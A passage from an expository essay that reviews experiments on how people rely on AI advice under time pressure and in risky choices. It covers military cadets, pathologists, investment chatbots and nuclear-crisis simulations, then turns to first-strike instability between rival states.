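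### Cadets and civilians

Soldiers will use such systems in war. Kahn, Horowitz and Resnick Samotin (2026), in *What is Human in Judgment?*, gave the same survey to 236 cadets at West Point, where the US Army trains many of its officers. They compared the cadets with 702 people from the earlier sample who were 25 or younger and had attended university.

Kahn and colleagues looked only at the easier rounds with AI advice, in which respondents could see enough to check the answer themselves. Civilians changed to a wrong answer on the AI's advice in 9.0% of these rounds and cadets in 3.9%. These percentages include rounds in which the advice was correct and nobody could make this mistake. For the rounds with wrong advice, after adjusting for age, sex, practice scores and attitudes to AI, they estimated that civilians switched to the AI's answer 18% of the time and cadets 8%. The rate must be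 higher among people whose first answer was right, because these estimates also include people who already shared the AI's error and so could not switch to it.

The cadets also paid more attention to how thoroughly the adviser had been tested. They changed their answer nearly twice as often for an extensively tested adviser as for one still in testing, while the comparable civilians hardly distinguished between the two. Whether the adviser was a human or an AI made little difference to the cadets. They were more enthusiastic than civilians about the uses of AI but more doubtful that it is more accurate than people. Kahn and colleagues conclude that the cadets' trust is better calibrated, meaning that it follows the system's reliability more closely.

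Their figures for algorithm aversion, the rejection of advice that is better than one's own judgement, are harder to interpret. They report that both groups rejected correct AI advice in about 45% of the rounds. The advice was correct in only about half of the rounds, so people would have had to reject roughly nine correct recommendations in ten. The figure makes sense only if it includes respondents who were right from the start and had nothing to change. Kahn and colleagues acknowledge that they can't separate distrust of the algorithm from confidence in one's first answer. So the cadets were better at resisting wrong advice, but it is unclear whether they were better at accepting correct advice.

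It is also unclear why the cadets did better. Kahn and colleagues suspect that military training and education about AI helped. Yet in their statistical model, neither knowledge of AI nor practice scores predicted who would follow wrong advice, and the difference between cadets and civilians remained after adjusting for both. The civilians answered in 2022 and the cadets in 2025, when far more people had used AI. The cadets were also volunteers from one American institution, while the civilians came from nine countries.

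A survey can't reproduce the conditions of a real strike. Respondents worked alone and their mistakes killed no one, whereas a real officer has colleagues to consult and a commander to answer to, and may also have orders about how to use the system. Kahn and colleagues point out that if standard procedures tell soldiers to trust an algorithm more than its accuracy warrants, the error lies with the organisation, and an experiment on individuals would not detect it.

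### Does it matter that the adviser is a machine?

People also follow bad advice from other people. To isolate the effect of the machine, *Examining human reliance on artificial intelligence in decision making* (Pearson, Dror and colleagues, 2026) compared people who believed their advice came from AI with people who believed it came from humans. The 295 participants judged whether 80 pictures of faces showed real people or were synthetic. Each picture came with a prediction, and half of the predictions were wrong.

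Half of the 80 predictions were wrong, so participants who ignored them would still have agreed with about 40, whatever their skill. On average, participants agreed with 48.4 when the source was supposedly AI and 46.9 when it was supposedly human, a difference small enough to be chance. The predictions therefore swayed about seven or eight of the 80 answers in either case.

Pearson and colleagues infer that participants used the advice strategically, because they agreed more often with correct predictions than with wrong ones. But anyone who could tell whether most of the faces were real or synthetic without advice would show the same pattern. Another of their results does point to something particular about AI. Among people who received AI predictions, those with more positive attitudes to AI were worse at telling real faces from synthetic ones, whereas trust in other people made no such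 difference among those who received human predictions.

If the label matters this little, machine assessments are dangerous more because they are numerous and arrive early than because people place special faith in machines. Software can mislead more people than a human adviser who is wrong half the time, even if the software is wrong much less often. The adviser influences a few decisions a day, while the software comments on every decision before anyone has looked at it.

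### When the data contradict the machine

People in the aircraft survey had only a few seconds and incomplete information. A small experiment for an undergraduate thesis gave its 113 participants more information. They faced five invented nuclear crises between the United States and North Korea, similar to the situation the Soviet officer Stanislav Petrov faced in 1983. In each crisis, they had one minute and 45 seconds to read 25 warning indicators, estimate the chance that North Korea would launch and decide whether to strike first.

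After each of the first four crises, participants learned whether North Korea had launched. One group worked from the indicators alone. A second group also read risk assessments, supposedly from an AI, that were sensible in all four crises. A third group read similar assessments, but one contained a glaring error. In the fifth crisis, the indicators looked fairly harmless, but the supposed AI put the chance of an attack at 67% and recommended a strike.

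Among participants whose AI had been reliable, 31.4% launched a nuclear strike, compared with 8.8% of those without an AI and 9.1% of those who had seen the AI fail. All three groups could see the same 25 indicators, so participants who launched because of the AI's assessment gave it more weight than evidence they could read for themselves.

With 113 people in three groups, these percentages come to about eleven launches in one group and three or four in each of the others. Two-thirds of the participants reported no significant expertise in the subject, and only one crisis tested their reliance on the AI. No group had a human adviser, and given Pearson and colleagues' result, a trusted colleague with the same record would quite possibly have been just as persuasive.

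The result fits what we would expect of people who learn from experience. Four correct assessments in a row are a reason to trust the fifth, but they are also a very small sample, like the few clicks in the experiments with gambles. If a machine failed once in a hundred crises, nearly everyone who watched it handle four would see no failures.

### What haste does without a machine

All the participants in the nuclear experiment had the same time limit, so it can't show how much haste contributed. To measure that, researchers have to vary the time available, and many have done so in studies without a machine. Haste usually makes people less accurate. *Time Pressure Increases Automation Reliance in a Face Matching Task* reviews research in which people judging whether two faces matched were right nearly 90% of the time when they could look for two seconds, and about 60% of the time when they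 had a fifth of a second.

Time pressure may increase some errors more than others. *Visual search behavior and performance in luggage screening* reports an experiment in which people searching luggage for target items were 90.4% accurate under low time pressure and 83.7% accurate under high time pressure. Missed targets, the more dangerous mistake, rose by about nine percentage points and false alarms by four. An automated aid did not make up for this, as participants were slightly less accurate with it (86.3%) than without it (88.3%).

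Haste might also change how much risk people will accept. Prospect theory predicts that, at even odds, people avoid risk when they stand to gain and take it when they stand to lose. For example, many people would take a certain $50 over a coin toss for $100, but would toss a coin to lose either $100 or nothing rather than lose $50 for certain.

Martin Kocher, Julius Pahlke and Stefan Trautmann reported in 2013 that time pressure left people's caution with gains unchanged but made them cautious with losses too, so they would be more likely to accept a certain loss instead of gambling to avoid it. In 2017, Michael Kirchler and colleagues ran experiments with over 1,700 people in three countries. They had some people answer within 7 seconds and made others wait before answering. Unlike in the 2013 study, those in a hurry gambled more with losses. They were also more cautious with gains, although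 this result was weaker.

Part of the conflict may arise because Kirchler and colleagues compared hurried people with people who had to wait, and being made to wait could also change decisions. Random answers could play a part too. If 70% of people would normally gamble with a loss, and haste makes four answers in ten random, the share who gamble falls to 62% (0.6 × 70% + 0.4 × 50%), even though nobody has become more cautious. Kirchler and colleagues estimated this randomness separately from people's attitude to risk. Randomness can only pull choices towards an even split, however, so it could not by itself make most people prefer the certain loss.

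In an emergency, people mostly choose between losses, and the two results contradict each other on such choices. These experiments don't show whether a hurried engineer at Wivenhoe would be more inclined to flood the rural bridges early or to wait and risk a worse flood in the city. They also involved small sums of money, and the fear of flooding a city may affect people differently.

### Pathologists against the clock

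A machine's assessment could make up for some of the accuracy that people lose in a hurry, or it could add errors of its own. Rosbach and colleagues looked for both effects in 28 people who work in pathology, most with over 15 years' experience. The participants estimated what percentage of the cells in a tissue image were tumour cells. Laboratories need this figure because some genetic tests are unreliable when the sample contains too few tumour cells.

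Each expert first estimated 20 images alone. Two weeks later, they estimated the same images again with an AI program's estimate on the screen. The program was very accurate for about half the images and made substantial errors on many of the others. In each round, the experts had a 10-second countdown for half the images.

On average, the program made the experts' estimates more accurate. Without it, they were off by 13.6 percentage points when they had time and 15.3 when they were in a hurry. With it, the errors were 11.7 and 12.2 points, so time pressure increased their errors less when they had the program's help.

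For the stricter test, Rosbach and colleagues counted an estimate as correct if it fell on the right side of 25%, the minimum for one common genetic test. In 38 of the 560 assisted estimates, or about 7%, an expert moved from the right side to the wrong one in line with the program. In 29, the program led an expert from the wrong side to the right one. So although the estimates became more accurate on average, the program led experts to the wrong side of the threshold that would matter for a patient slightly more often than to the right side.

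Some of the 38 reversals may have had nothing to do with the program. An expert who estimates 23% one week could easily say 27% two weeks later. Rosbach and colleagues had no group that repeated the task without the program, so they can't say how often this happened. But 7% is a share of all the assisted estimates, including those where the program was right, so the risk when it was wrong must have been higher.

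These reversals were equally common in hurried and unhurried estimates, with 19 among the 280 in each group. The errors in them were larger on average when the estimates were hurried, at 27.8 points compared with 19.4. But 19 cases per group is few, and the sizes of the errors varied so widely that the difference could well be chance.

The evidence that haste increased the experts' reliance on the program is stronger. Rosbach and colleagues used a variant of the weight of advice that always lies between 0 and 1:

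reliance = |final − first| / (|final − advice| + |final − first|)

The vertical bars mean that only the size of a difference counts. When the final estimate lies between the first estimate and the advice, this formula gives the same result as the ordinary one. Average reliance was 0.48 without the countdown and 0.54 with it, a statistically significant rise.

This variant wrongly counts a move away from the program's advice as partly following it. If an expert first says 20%, sees advice of 40% and ends up at 10%, the ordinary weight of advice is −0.5, but the variant gives 10 / (30 + 10), or 0.25. Rosbach and colleagues also ran a regression, which doesn't have this problem. It estimates how much the program's figure and the expert's own earlier figure each contributed to the final one. Under time pressure, the program's contribution rose from 0.41 to 0.48, and the contribution of the expert's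 earlier figure fell from 0.57 to 0.50.

A rise of this size may be sensible. The experts' unaided estimates were less accurate under time pressure, and the less accurate people are, the more weight they should give the program's estimate. Suppose the program's typical error was 13 points, an invented figure. The experts' own error was 13.6 points without time pressure, which makes the best weight for the program's estimate 0.52. Under time pressure their error was 15.3 points, which makes it 0.58. That increase is as large as the one Rosbach and colleagues observed. Their result shows that time pressure gives the program more influence, but not that the experts were wrong to rely on it more.

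The study's other findings give more reason to worry that people won't notice when they rely on a machine too much. The experts felt more confident in their estimates when they had the program's help, and the more confident they were in an assisted estimate, the more they had relied on the program for it. Experts who had been in the profession longer relied on the program less.

### Before or after the first answer

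In Rosbach and colleagues' experiment, the experts could see the program's figure while they worked. Swaroop, Gajos and colleagues (2023), in *Accuracy-Time Tradeoffs in AI-Assisted Decision Making under Time Pressure*, tested whether it matters when the machine's answer appears. Participants played doctors who prescribed medicines to sick aliens by applying logical rules to each alien's symptoms. Some saw an AI's recommendation from the start. Others had to give their own answer first and could change it after seeing the recommendation. The AI recommended the best medicine 60% of the time, an acceptable but inferior one 20% and a wrong one 20%.

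Swaroop and colleagues defined over-reliance as the share of inferior or wrong recommendations that participants ended up agreeing with. In their second experiment, half of the 316 participants worked without a timer, and half saw timers meant to get them to finish each puzzle within a minute. When the recommendation came first, over-reliance rose from 41% without time pressure to 59% with it. When participants answered first, it rose from 36% to 44%, a difference that was not statistically significant.

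Participants who saw the recommendation first also sped up the most. Their average time per puzzle fell from 76 seconds to 41, while participants who answered first went from 79 seconds to 55. Those who saw the recommendation first apparently saved some of that time by checking the AI less.

Yet time pressure barely lowered the scores of participants who saw the AI's recommendation first. On a scale where 1 means choosing the best medicine every time, they scored 0.77 without time pressure and 0.74 with it, while participants without any AI fell from 0.66 to 0.51. The AI alone would have scored 0.70, so a hurried person who copied it blindly would have done much better than one working alone. If only the average score counts, these participants were right to rely on the AI.

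Hurried participants who saw the recommendation first accepted most of the AI's mistakes. The average doesn't show this loss because the game had many puzzles of equal value, and the AI's correct answers more than made up for its mistakes. In a complex environment, where one missed error could do more harm than a thousand correct decisions prevent, relying on the AI this way could be a very bad trade, and the people doing it would see only that the work was going well.

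Participants also differed in how much they relied on the AI, and most of those who over-relied on it in the first ten minutes did so again in the next ten. Swaroop and colleagues split participants into two halves by how much they over-relied. The half that over-relied less was more accurate than either the AI alone or people without it, even under time pressure. The other half was no more accurate than the AI alone.

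Time pressure may also increase reliance on AI when deadlines are measured in hours. In *Offloading Score*, Padmakumar, Ibrahim and colleagues (2026) had 40 software developers build small web applications with AI tools, giving half of them one hour and the other half four. They estimated how many steps each developer would have needed without AI, then scored the share of those steps that the AI had saved. A developer who took 12 steps on a job that would take 20 by hand would score 8 / 20, or 0.4. The average score was 0.45 with the short deadline and 0.31 with the long one. But the researchers took it as known that time pressure increases reliance, and ran the experiment to check that their new measure would detect it. Two more familiar measures, the share of AI-written code that developers kept and their own reports of mental effort, showed no significant difference between the groups.

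### Why haste sometimes reduces reliance

Studies have not always found that time pressure makes people rely more on machines. Rosbach and colleagues cite work by Rieger and Manzey (2022) in which people relied less on automation when time was critical. Swaroop and colleagues describe experiments by Cao and colleagues in which participants always answered before they saw the AI's recommendation. Having less time to study the problem at the start had no consistent effect on their reliance, but having less time to reconsider after seeing the recommendation usually reduced it.

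Much of this can be explained by people in a hurry doing whatever takes the least effort. When the machine's answer is on the screen from the start, the quickest thing is to accept it, but someone who has already committed to an answer can save time by keeping it, because changing it means reading the advice, comparing the two answers and deciding between them. Haste would then make people more likely to settle on whichever answer came first.

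Swaroop and colleagues' second experiment supports this in part. Over-reliance rose clearly only when the AI went first. But it didn't fall when participants went first, whereas in Cao and colleagues' experiments it usually did. That may be because the timers hurried participants' first answers as well as their reconsideration, and people who know they rushed their first answer have less reason to defend it.

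How hard the advice is to check probably matters too. In the alien puzzles, participants could check whether a medicine would work much more quickly than they could find the best one, which made it easy to accept a recommendation that was adequate but inferior. Where checking takes as long as doing the task, people in a hurry can only accept the machine's answer or ignore it, and their choice may depend on whether they have seen the machine fail.

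The studies also use different measures. One is the weight of advice, where an increase can reflect good sense. Another is the number of correct judgements overturned by wrong advice, each of which is a loss. Haste made the pathologists rely more on the program but did not increase the number of correct judgements overturned, so whether haste appeared to matter depended on which measure was used.

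If the order of the answers explains the difference, the third claim holds mainly for systems in which the machine goes first. At Lake Mendocino, where the software calculates a release before anyone proposes one, a short deadline should make operators more likely to accept it. At Wivenhoe, where engineers propose releases and the software predicts the effects, the same deadline might instead make them more likely to keep to their first plan. That would also be a failure of judgement, but the machine would not have caused it. Making people answer first takes time, so whether designers should require it in every system is a separate question.

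Extra time may also fail to undo the effect immediately. In Swaroop and colleagues' first experiment, 159 participants alternated between five-minute blocks with and without timers. Over-reliance on recommendations shown first did not rise significantly in the timed blocks, probably because participants carried their habits from one block to the next. Those who started without a timer worked slowly at first, but after one timed block they kept working faster even without timers. A control room that has worked against the clock all night might likewise keep approving releases at the same speed after the rain has stopped, though a twenty-minute experiment on treating fictional aliens is weak evidence for that.

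## Do people take greater risks when a machine has assessed the risk?

The argument's fourth claim is that the stakes rise, but people who accept a machine's mistakes in a hurry don't necessarily gamble more than they would have alone. The stakes can rise if people make riskier choices, more choices or less reversible ones. An investor who starts using a chatbot, for example, might put more of her savings into volatile shares, trade every week instead of once a year, or buy something she can't sell for twenty years.

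A rough formula shows how the three combine:

expected loss per year = number of decisions × chance of a bad outcome × size of the loss

Expected loss depends on the number of decisions, the chance that each one turns out badly, and the size of the loss when it does. Riskier choices raise the chance or the size. Less reversible choices raise the size, because nobody can cut the loss short. These quantities can move in opposite directions. If software halves the chance of a bad outcome but lets a team make five times as many decisions, the expected loss is two and a half times as large, assuming the size of each loss stays the same.

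### Why better prediction can justify more risk

Taking more risk after a good assessment can be sensible. Agrawal, Gans and Goldfarb (2019) showed in *Exploring the Impact of Artificial Intelligence* that prediction raises productivity by allowing people to make riskier decisions, but that it can also make outcomes more variable.

Suppose a farmer can plant early or wait. If she plants early, she gains 10 units when there is no late frost and loses 20 when there is one. If she waits, she gains and loses nothing. The chance of a late frost is 40%. Without a forecast, her average return from planting early is 0.6 × 10 − 0.4 × 20 = −2 units, so she waits every year and never loses a crop.

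Now she gets a forecast that is right 90% of the time, whether or not frost is coming, and she plants early only when it predicts no frost. It predicts no frost correctly in 54% of years and wrongly in 4%, so she plants early in 58% of years. She gains 0.54 × 10 − 0.04 × 20 = 4.6 on average. But she now loses a crop in 4% of years, which never happened before.

Here is how the result depends on the forecast's accuracy, if she always follows it:

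| Accuracy of the forecast | Years she plants early | Years she loses a crop | Average result |
|---|---|---|---|
| No forecast | 0% | 0% | 0 |
| 90% | 58% | 4% | +4.6 |
| 60% | 52% | 16% | +0.4 |
| 50% | 50% | 20% | −1.0 |

With an accuracy of *a*, the average result is 14*a* − 8, so following the forecast loses money once its accuracy falls below about 57%. If the farmer knew this had happened, she would go back to waiting. The danger is that accuracy falls without her noticing, perhaps because the climate has shifted since the forecast was built. She would still plant early in about half of all years, but the chance of frost in those years would rise from 7% at 90% accuracy to 31% at 60%.

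The same forecast can also make people more careful. If the chance of frost were 20%, planting early without a forecast would bring an average of +4, so the farmer would do it every year and lose a crop in 20% of them. With the 90% forecast, she would plant early in 74% of years and lose a crop in 2% of all years. Better prediction therefore leads people to take more risk where they would otherwise have held back, and less where they would have gone ahead without it.

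In their fuller model, Agrawal and colleagues assume that people who know nothing further choose the safe option, and that people don't know at first what the risky option would be worth in each situation. Under these assumptions, even a perfect prediction of the situation doesn't change people's choice by itself. A farmer who knows that frost is coming, but not whether her seedlings can survive it, has no reason to change her plans. She takes the risk only after judging what would happen to the crop.

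Doing less can be the riskier choice. In one radiology example, a biopsy is costly but safe, because it settles whether the patient has cancer. A better prediction from a scan gives doctors the confidence to skip the biopsy, but if the prediction is wrong, a cancer goes untreated.

### Riskier choices

Unlike the farmer, most people don't follow a forecast exactly. In *Do People Follow AI Advice?*, Choi, Kim and colleagues (2026) measured how much an AI's recommendation changes the risk people take. Their 400 participants were South Korean employees aged 35 to 55 who choose the investments in their own workplace pensions. Each participant divided an imaginary pension among eleven products, saw a portfolio recommended by an AI and could then revise their first choice. Each participant's bonus depended on the simulated performance of their final portfolio, so a riskier portfolio made the bonus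 less certain.

Participants received one of two recommended portfolios at random. The aggressive portfolio put 30% into one very risky product, while the cautious one put 5% into it. The aggressive portfolio's expected annual return was 3.12 percentage points higher, and its volatility, or typical swing in returns, was 6.26 points higher. Both recommendations came from OpenAI models given the same information about the products.

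About 37% of the difference between the two recommendations carried over into people's final portfolios. This figure is comparable to an average weight of advice, because two similar groups that each move 37% of the way towards different recommendations end up 37% as far apart as the recommendations are. The figure is within the range that Rosbach and colleagues found in earlier research, so the pension savers weren't unusually trusting. About a fifth of them changed nothing, and those who revised their portfolios moved about halfway towards the recommendation on average.

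The AI's recommendation changed how much risk people took, but Choi and colleagues found no detectable difference between the two groups' Sharpe ratios, which measure the extra return for each unit of volatility. Adding a short explanation to the recommendation made no detectable difference either. Many people also misjudged their own portfolios. About 27% thought their first choice had both a higher return and a lower risk than the AI's, which was true of only 3%.

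This is the most direct evidence that an AI's advice changes how much financial risk people accept. People who saw the aggressive portfolio moved towards more risk, and people who saw the cautious one moved towards less. Everyone received a recommendation, so the experiment can't show whether people take more risk with an AI adviser than without one. The pension was also imaginary, and the bonus was at most 30,000 won, far less than typical retirement savings.

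A chatbot that argues for a choice may have a stronger effect than a column of figures. *AI Persuasion and Financial-Decision Making* (Greubel, Guhling and Herweg, 2026) had 3,700 participants, 2,300 of whom played investors. Investors first decided how much of a regular income to put into an index fund. They then chose between two providers of the same fund. One charged 2 units at purchase and 9% at the end, and the other charged 6 units and 3%.

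Which provider was better depended on the amount invested, regardless of how the market performed. An investor who put in 50 units at a time would have 48 × 0.91 = 43.68 units left after fees with the first provider and 44 × 0.97 = 42.68 with the second, before any growth or loss. The second provider was better for investments of 67 units or more.

Without advice, 64% of investors chose the better provider. That share rose to 87% when researchers instructed the chatbot to promote the better provider, and fell to 34% when they instructed it to promote the worse one. Telling investors that the chatbot came from a bank with a financial interest in their choice made no significant difference. Other participants acted as advisers and earned a commission if they persuaded the investor, but they had a smaller effect. When they promoted the better provider, 80% of investors chose it, and when they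 promoted the worse one, 49% still chose the better one.

When Greubel and colleagues asked the same model in a separate check which provider was better, it chose correctly 99% of the time, so the chatbot's influence did not come from a failure to understand the fees. Choosing the worse provider did not expose investors to more risk either, because it paid less in every possible market and they had fixed the amount at stake before the conversation began. The experiment shows that a chatbot can lead people into or out of a mistake, depending on its instructions, but it does not show that a chatbot makes people take greater risks.

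Conversation doesn't always have this effect. In *People prefer AI to human advice in multi-turn conversations* (2026), people decided how to split a possible £97 prize between themselves and a malaria charity. Some discussed it first with ChatGPT or another person, but neither kind of advice changed what they did. This may be because the choice depended mainly on how much people cared about the charity, so an adviser had few facts to correct or distort.

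### What the machines recommend

If people move partway towards whatever an AI suggests, the overall effect on risk depends on what AI systems suggest. Two groups of researchers have compared chatbots' investment advice with a standard and reached opposite conclusions.

In *Biased echoes* (2025), Winder, Hildebrand and Hartmann asked ChatGPT, Copilot and Gemini how to invest $10,000. They varied the investor's age and appetite for risk, and compared the answers with a fund that holds shares from around the world. The recommended portfolios held over 93% of their shares in US companies, compared with 59% in the fund. More than half of the money went into single shares or funds whose managers pick investments. Up to 28% went into the three shares that had recently been traded most, compared with 9% in the fund. Asking ChatGPT to avoid common investment mistakes reduced the proportion in US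 companies only to about 80%.

These portfolios were more concentrated than the world fund, and in that sense riskier, but they were not necessarily riskier than what the investors would have bought themselves. Someone who would otherwise have put all $10,000 into one technology company would be safer with the chatbot's portfolio. Some of the risk measures are also odd. One was fees. Another was concentration in one sector, which counted against Copilot when it put over 46% of a cautious investor's money into government bonds and similar assets, even though many advisers would consider that prudent.

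The main experiment used ChatGPT 3.5, and the follow-up used models from 2024. King's Business School's *AI investment advice may sacrifice returns without reducing risk* (2026) describes a comparison of nine models with 190 professional advisers. Each model and adviser chose among seven portfolios for the same ten fictional wealthy clients. Most models recommended safer portfolios than the advisers did. However, some newer models recommended more risk, and one version of GPT-5.2 closely matched the advisers overall.

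The extra caution reduced returns. Over 20 years, £100,000 would have grown to an estimated £189,100 under the most cautious AI and £230,700 under the average human recommendation, with little difference in long-term volatility. A typical adviser's fee of 1% a year would have reduced the human figure to about £190,300, removing nearly all of the advantage.

The two results are compatible, because a portfolio can hold a cautious proportion of shares and still concentrate them in one country. The studies also used different standards, a world fund in one and professional advisers in the other. Neither study included investors who acted on the advice, so they show only whether the recommendations would push people towards more or less risk. Many of the models tested at King's would probably push someone towards less risk if that person would have chosen a risky portfolio without advice.

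### Feeling protected

A machine could also make people bolder without recommending anything. Drivers with better brakes may drive faster, an adjustment researchers call risk compensation. Someone who believes software will catch her mistakes might likewise take risks she would otherwise avoid.

Steeven Villa and colleagues tested a related idea in *The placebo effect of human augmentation* (2023), using a card game in which turning over more cards can bring both gains and losses. Participants believed a device was enhancing their thinking, although it did nothing. Those who expected it to help took greater risks. The study gives only weak support to arguments about AI and risk-taking, because participants believed the device was improving their thinking, not assessing the risk for them.

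People's expectation that AI will improve their performance seems hard to remove. According to *AI enhances our performance* (2023), the placebo effect of AI persists even when people hear negative descriptions of the system. If so, warning labels may do little to stop people from overestimating their abilities. This doesn't show that such overconfidence leads to riskier decisions at work.

Belief in a machine's predictions can also lead people to give up a guaranteed reward. *Faith in AI can narrow the futures individuals consider* (2026) used versions of a puzzle in which people can take a closed box alone or take it along with a guaranteed reward. The box holds a larger prize if a predictor expected them to take only the box. Across several scenarios, people gave up the guaranteed reward in 10.6% of cases when there was no prediction, 26.7% when an AI had made one and 36.6% when a human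 expert had.

Giving up the sure reward is a reasonable choice for anyone who believes the predictor is usually right, even though it looks like risk-taking. The prediction was also about the participants themselves, not about a danger in the world. Human experts had a somewhat larger effect than AI, so the result gives no reason to think that machines are especially likely to lead people to give up a sure reward.

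Shared responsibility is another possible cause. An official who approves a dangerous operation on a system's recommendation may expect part of the blame to fall on the system or its makers, and so accept a risk she would have refused if she alone were responsible. *Does AI and Human Advice Mitigate Punishment for Selfish Behavior?* (2025) examines how people assign blame for selfish choices made after advice from GPT-4 or a person, but this doesn't directly show whether expecting to share blame makes an official take more risk. A direct test would vary whether people expect to share the blame and measure how much risk they then take.

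### More choices

The clearest comparison between people with and without AI comes from five experiments on film trivia with 3,132 people, reported in *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"* (Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro, 2026). Participants were asked six questions about small visual details, such as the colour of a team's uniform, and could decline to answer any of them. Some could consult an AI, whose answers were almost always wrong because the researchers had chosen details that online text rarely mentions.

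In some versions, a correct answer earned 10 cents, a wrong answer lost 10 cents and declining cost nothing, so answering was worthwhile only if the chance of being right was above one half. In the third experiment, participants playing for money declined 41% of the questions when they had no AI and 8% when they could consult one. Their share of correct answers fell from 27% to 16%.

In the second experiment, average confidence also rose, from 30 to 76 out of 100, when participants could use the AI and no money was at stake. Playing for money made people consult the AI less often, but it did not restore their willingness to decline. The result was much the same when the AI's answer appeared on the screen unrequested, as machine assessments often do.

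Marcoccia and colleagues chose an AI that was nearly always wrong so that following it could not be a sensible way to save effort. The experiment is therefore a good test of whether people commit to an answer because one is available, but a poor guide to how much harm ordinary AI advice does. With an AI that was right 90% of the time, answering nearly every question would have been profitable. A wrong answer about a film also cost only 10 cents, and people might decline to answer more readily if a mistake could kill someone.

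The number of questions was fixed, so the study shows that people act in more of the cases put to them, not that they take on more cases. Research on real savings offers some evidence that they also take on more. Choi and colleagues cite Bianchi and Brière, who found that employees paid more attention to their savings plans and traded more after the introduction of robo-advice (software that recommends or manages investments). They also cite Rossi and Utkus, who found that robo-advice gave investors better-diversified portfolios and better returns for the risk they took. So people may make more decisions and still be better off, if each decision is good enough.

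If the number of decisions doubles and the possible loss from each stays the same, the chance of a bad outcome per decision has to halve to keep the total expected loss the same. An organisation that measures only the accuracy of single decisions would not notice if that total rose. In war, the equivalent is the number of targets, which was a concern in the Iran war. But that number depends on orders and staffing as well as on how willing individuals are to act.

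### Less reversible choices

Better prediction is most likely to make an action acceptable when the action is irreversible. If the farmer could replant after a frost and lose only 5 units instead of 20, planting early would gain her an average of 0.6 × 10 − 0.4 × 5 = 4 units, and she would do it without a forecast. People already take many risks they can undo. They hold back when a mistake would be large and permanent, so those are the cases where a forecast can change their minds.

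The largest loss worth risking also rises steeply with the forecast's accuracy. With a 90% forecast, planting early gains the farmer an average of 5.4 units a year from correct forecasts and exposes her to a loss in 4% of years. She breaks even if that loss is 5.4 / 0.04 = 135 units. With a 99% forecast, she gains 5.94 units a year and risks the loss in 0.4% of years, so she breaks even at 5.94 / 0.004 = 1,485 units.

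If she believes the forecast is 99% accurate, a possible loss of 1,000 units therefore looks worth risking. If its accuracy is really 90%, she loses an average of 34.6 units a year by following it. She probably wouldn't find out soon, because she has about a 66% chance (0.96^10) of going ten years without such a loss. An error in the estimated accuracy can be ruinous when the possible losses are large, even if it would hardly matter when they are small.

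This is a calculation about what a careful person should do, and there is hardly any evidence on whether real people behave this way. The closest experiment is the small one with invented nuclear crises, in which participants launched a strike more often when a previously reliable AI recommended it. Because the AI recommended the strike outright, the experiment shows that advice can lead people to choose an irreversible action. It doesn't show that having a machine assess the risk makes people prefer such actions. Wargames are closer to real crises, but their results depend on how rivals respond to each other as well as on how individuals treat risk.

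### Is it the advice or the speed?

None of these studies of risk compared a fast machine with a slow one. Choi and colleagues varied the content of the recommendation, and Marcoccia and colleagues varied whether people could get an answer at all. A slow but persuasive adviser might have had the same effects. Marcoccia and colleagues cite experiments by Shaw and Nave in which people who consulted an erring AI became less accurate but more confident, even under time pressure. This suggests that the advice can do harm whether or not people are rushed, but it doesn't show that rushing makes them take greater risks.

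Experiments on time pressure without a machine don't settle the matter either, because they have had conflicting results on whether haste makes people gamble more to avoid losses. To separate the effect of the machine from that of haste, researchers would need to give four groups the same risky choices, with or without a machine assessment and under a short or long deadline. If the assessment increased risk-taking only under the short deadline, speed would be an essential part of the problem. Giving people more time would not be enough if the increase appeared under both deadlines.

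The model gives one reason to expect haste to make people more cautious. In it, Agrawal and colleagues treat judgement as something that takes time. Suppose a person has a chance λ of working out what the risky option is worth in each period, and each period of delay leaves only a fraction δ of the value. Adding up the chances of finishing in the first period, the second and so on, the share of the value that survives the wait is on average

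λ / (1 − (1 − λ)δ)

Suppose the safe option is worth 5, and the risky one has a 60% chance of being worth 10 and a 40% chance of being worth −20. Someone who first works out which it is will take the risky option if it is worth 10 and the safe one otherwise, for an average of 8 before accounting for delay. If λ is 0.5 and δ is 0.9, she keeps 91% of that, or about 7.3, so thinking is better than taking the safe 5 immediately. If the situation is more urgent and δ is only 0.3, she keeps 59%, or about 4.7, and would do better to take the safe option at once.

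So in the model, a person without time to judge the risk falls back on the safe option. Real systems often work differently, because a person can follow the recommendation on the screen without judging the risk herself. If she has to approve each action, she can still refuse when she runs out of time. But if the software acts unless she stops it, the action goes ahead when she runs out of time, however risky it is.

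## Does faster assessment make crises between rivals more likely to escalate?

Speed may matter more in a crisis between armed states than in the settings considered so far, because each side's haste adds to the danger that the other side has to judge. Faster software for the engineers at Wivenhoe doesn't make the river rise sooner, but a government may well act sooner if it learns that its rival has bought faster software.

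In *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability*, Horowitz (2026) calls a situation stable when neither side feels pressure to strike first. War can still break out in a stable crisis, but only because a government has decided it wants or needs one. In an unstable crisis, two governments that both want peace can end up at war because each fears an attack by the other.

### Fear of being struck first

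The economist Thomas Schelling called this mechanism the reciprocal fear of surprise attack in *The Strategy of Conflict* (1960). In his example, a man goes downstairs at night with a gun and meets an armed burglar. Neither wants to shoot, but each knows that the other may shoot out of fear, which gives him a reason to shoot first. Each also knows that the other knows this.

A government that doesn't want war can compare two losses. Let F be its loss if it strikes first, S its loss if the rival strikes first, and p the chance that the rival will strike. If waiting costs nothing when no attack comes, its expected loss is p × S, so striking first looks better when

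p > F / S

Suppose both sides would have long warning of an attack. The side under attack could get its bombers off the ground and fire back before the missiles landed, so a surprise attack would achieve little. If F is 90 and S is 100 (invented numbers), the government should wait unless it thinks an attack is more than 90% likely.

Now suppose both sides would have little warning of an attack. A first strike destroys more of the rival's weapons, so F falls to 60. A strike by the rival does more damage, so S rises to 120. The threshold drops to 50%. F falls entirely because the rival has less warning, so a government can have more reason to attack simply because its rival has become more vulnerable.

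The rival's leaders make the same calculation, so p is not fixed. Suppose each side sees a 10% chance that the other wants war for its own reasons, and neither knows how likely an attack must seem before the other's peaceful leaders would strike first out of fear. If that threshold is equally likely to be anywhere from 0 to 100%, one peaceful leader in ten would strike when the chance seems to be 10%. The chance of attack is then 10% plus a tenth of the remaining 90%, or 19%. Both sides can work this out, and at 19% more leaders would strike, which raises the chance to 27%, then 34%, and eventually close to certainty. If no peaceful leader has a threshold below 50%, the chance stays at 10%. Real leaders won't reason this far, but short warning is dangerous for them in the same way, because it lowers the threshold at which the nervous ones would act.

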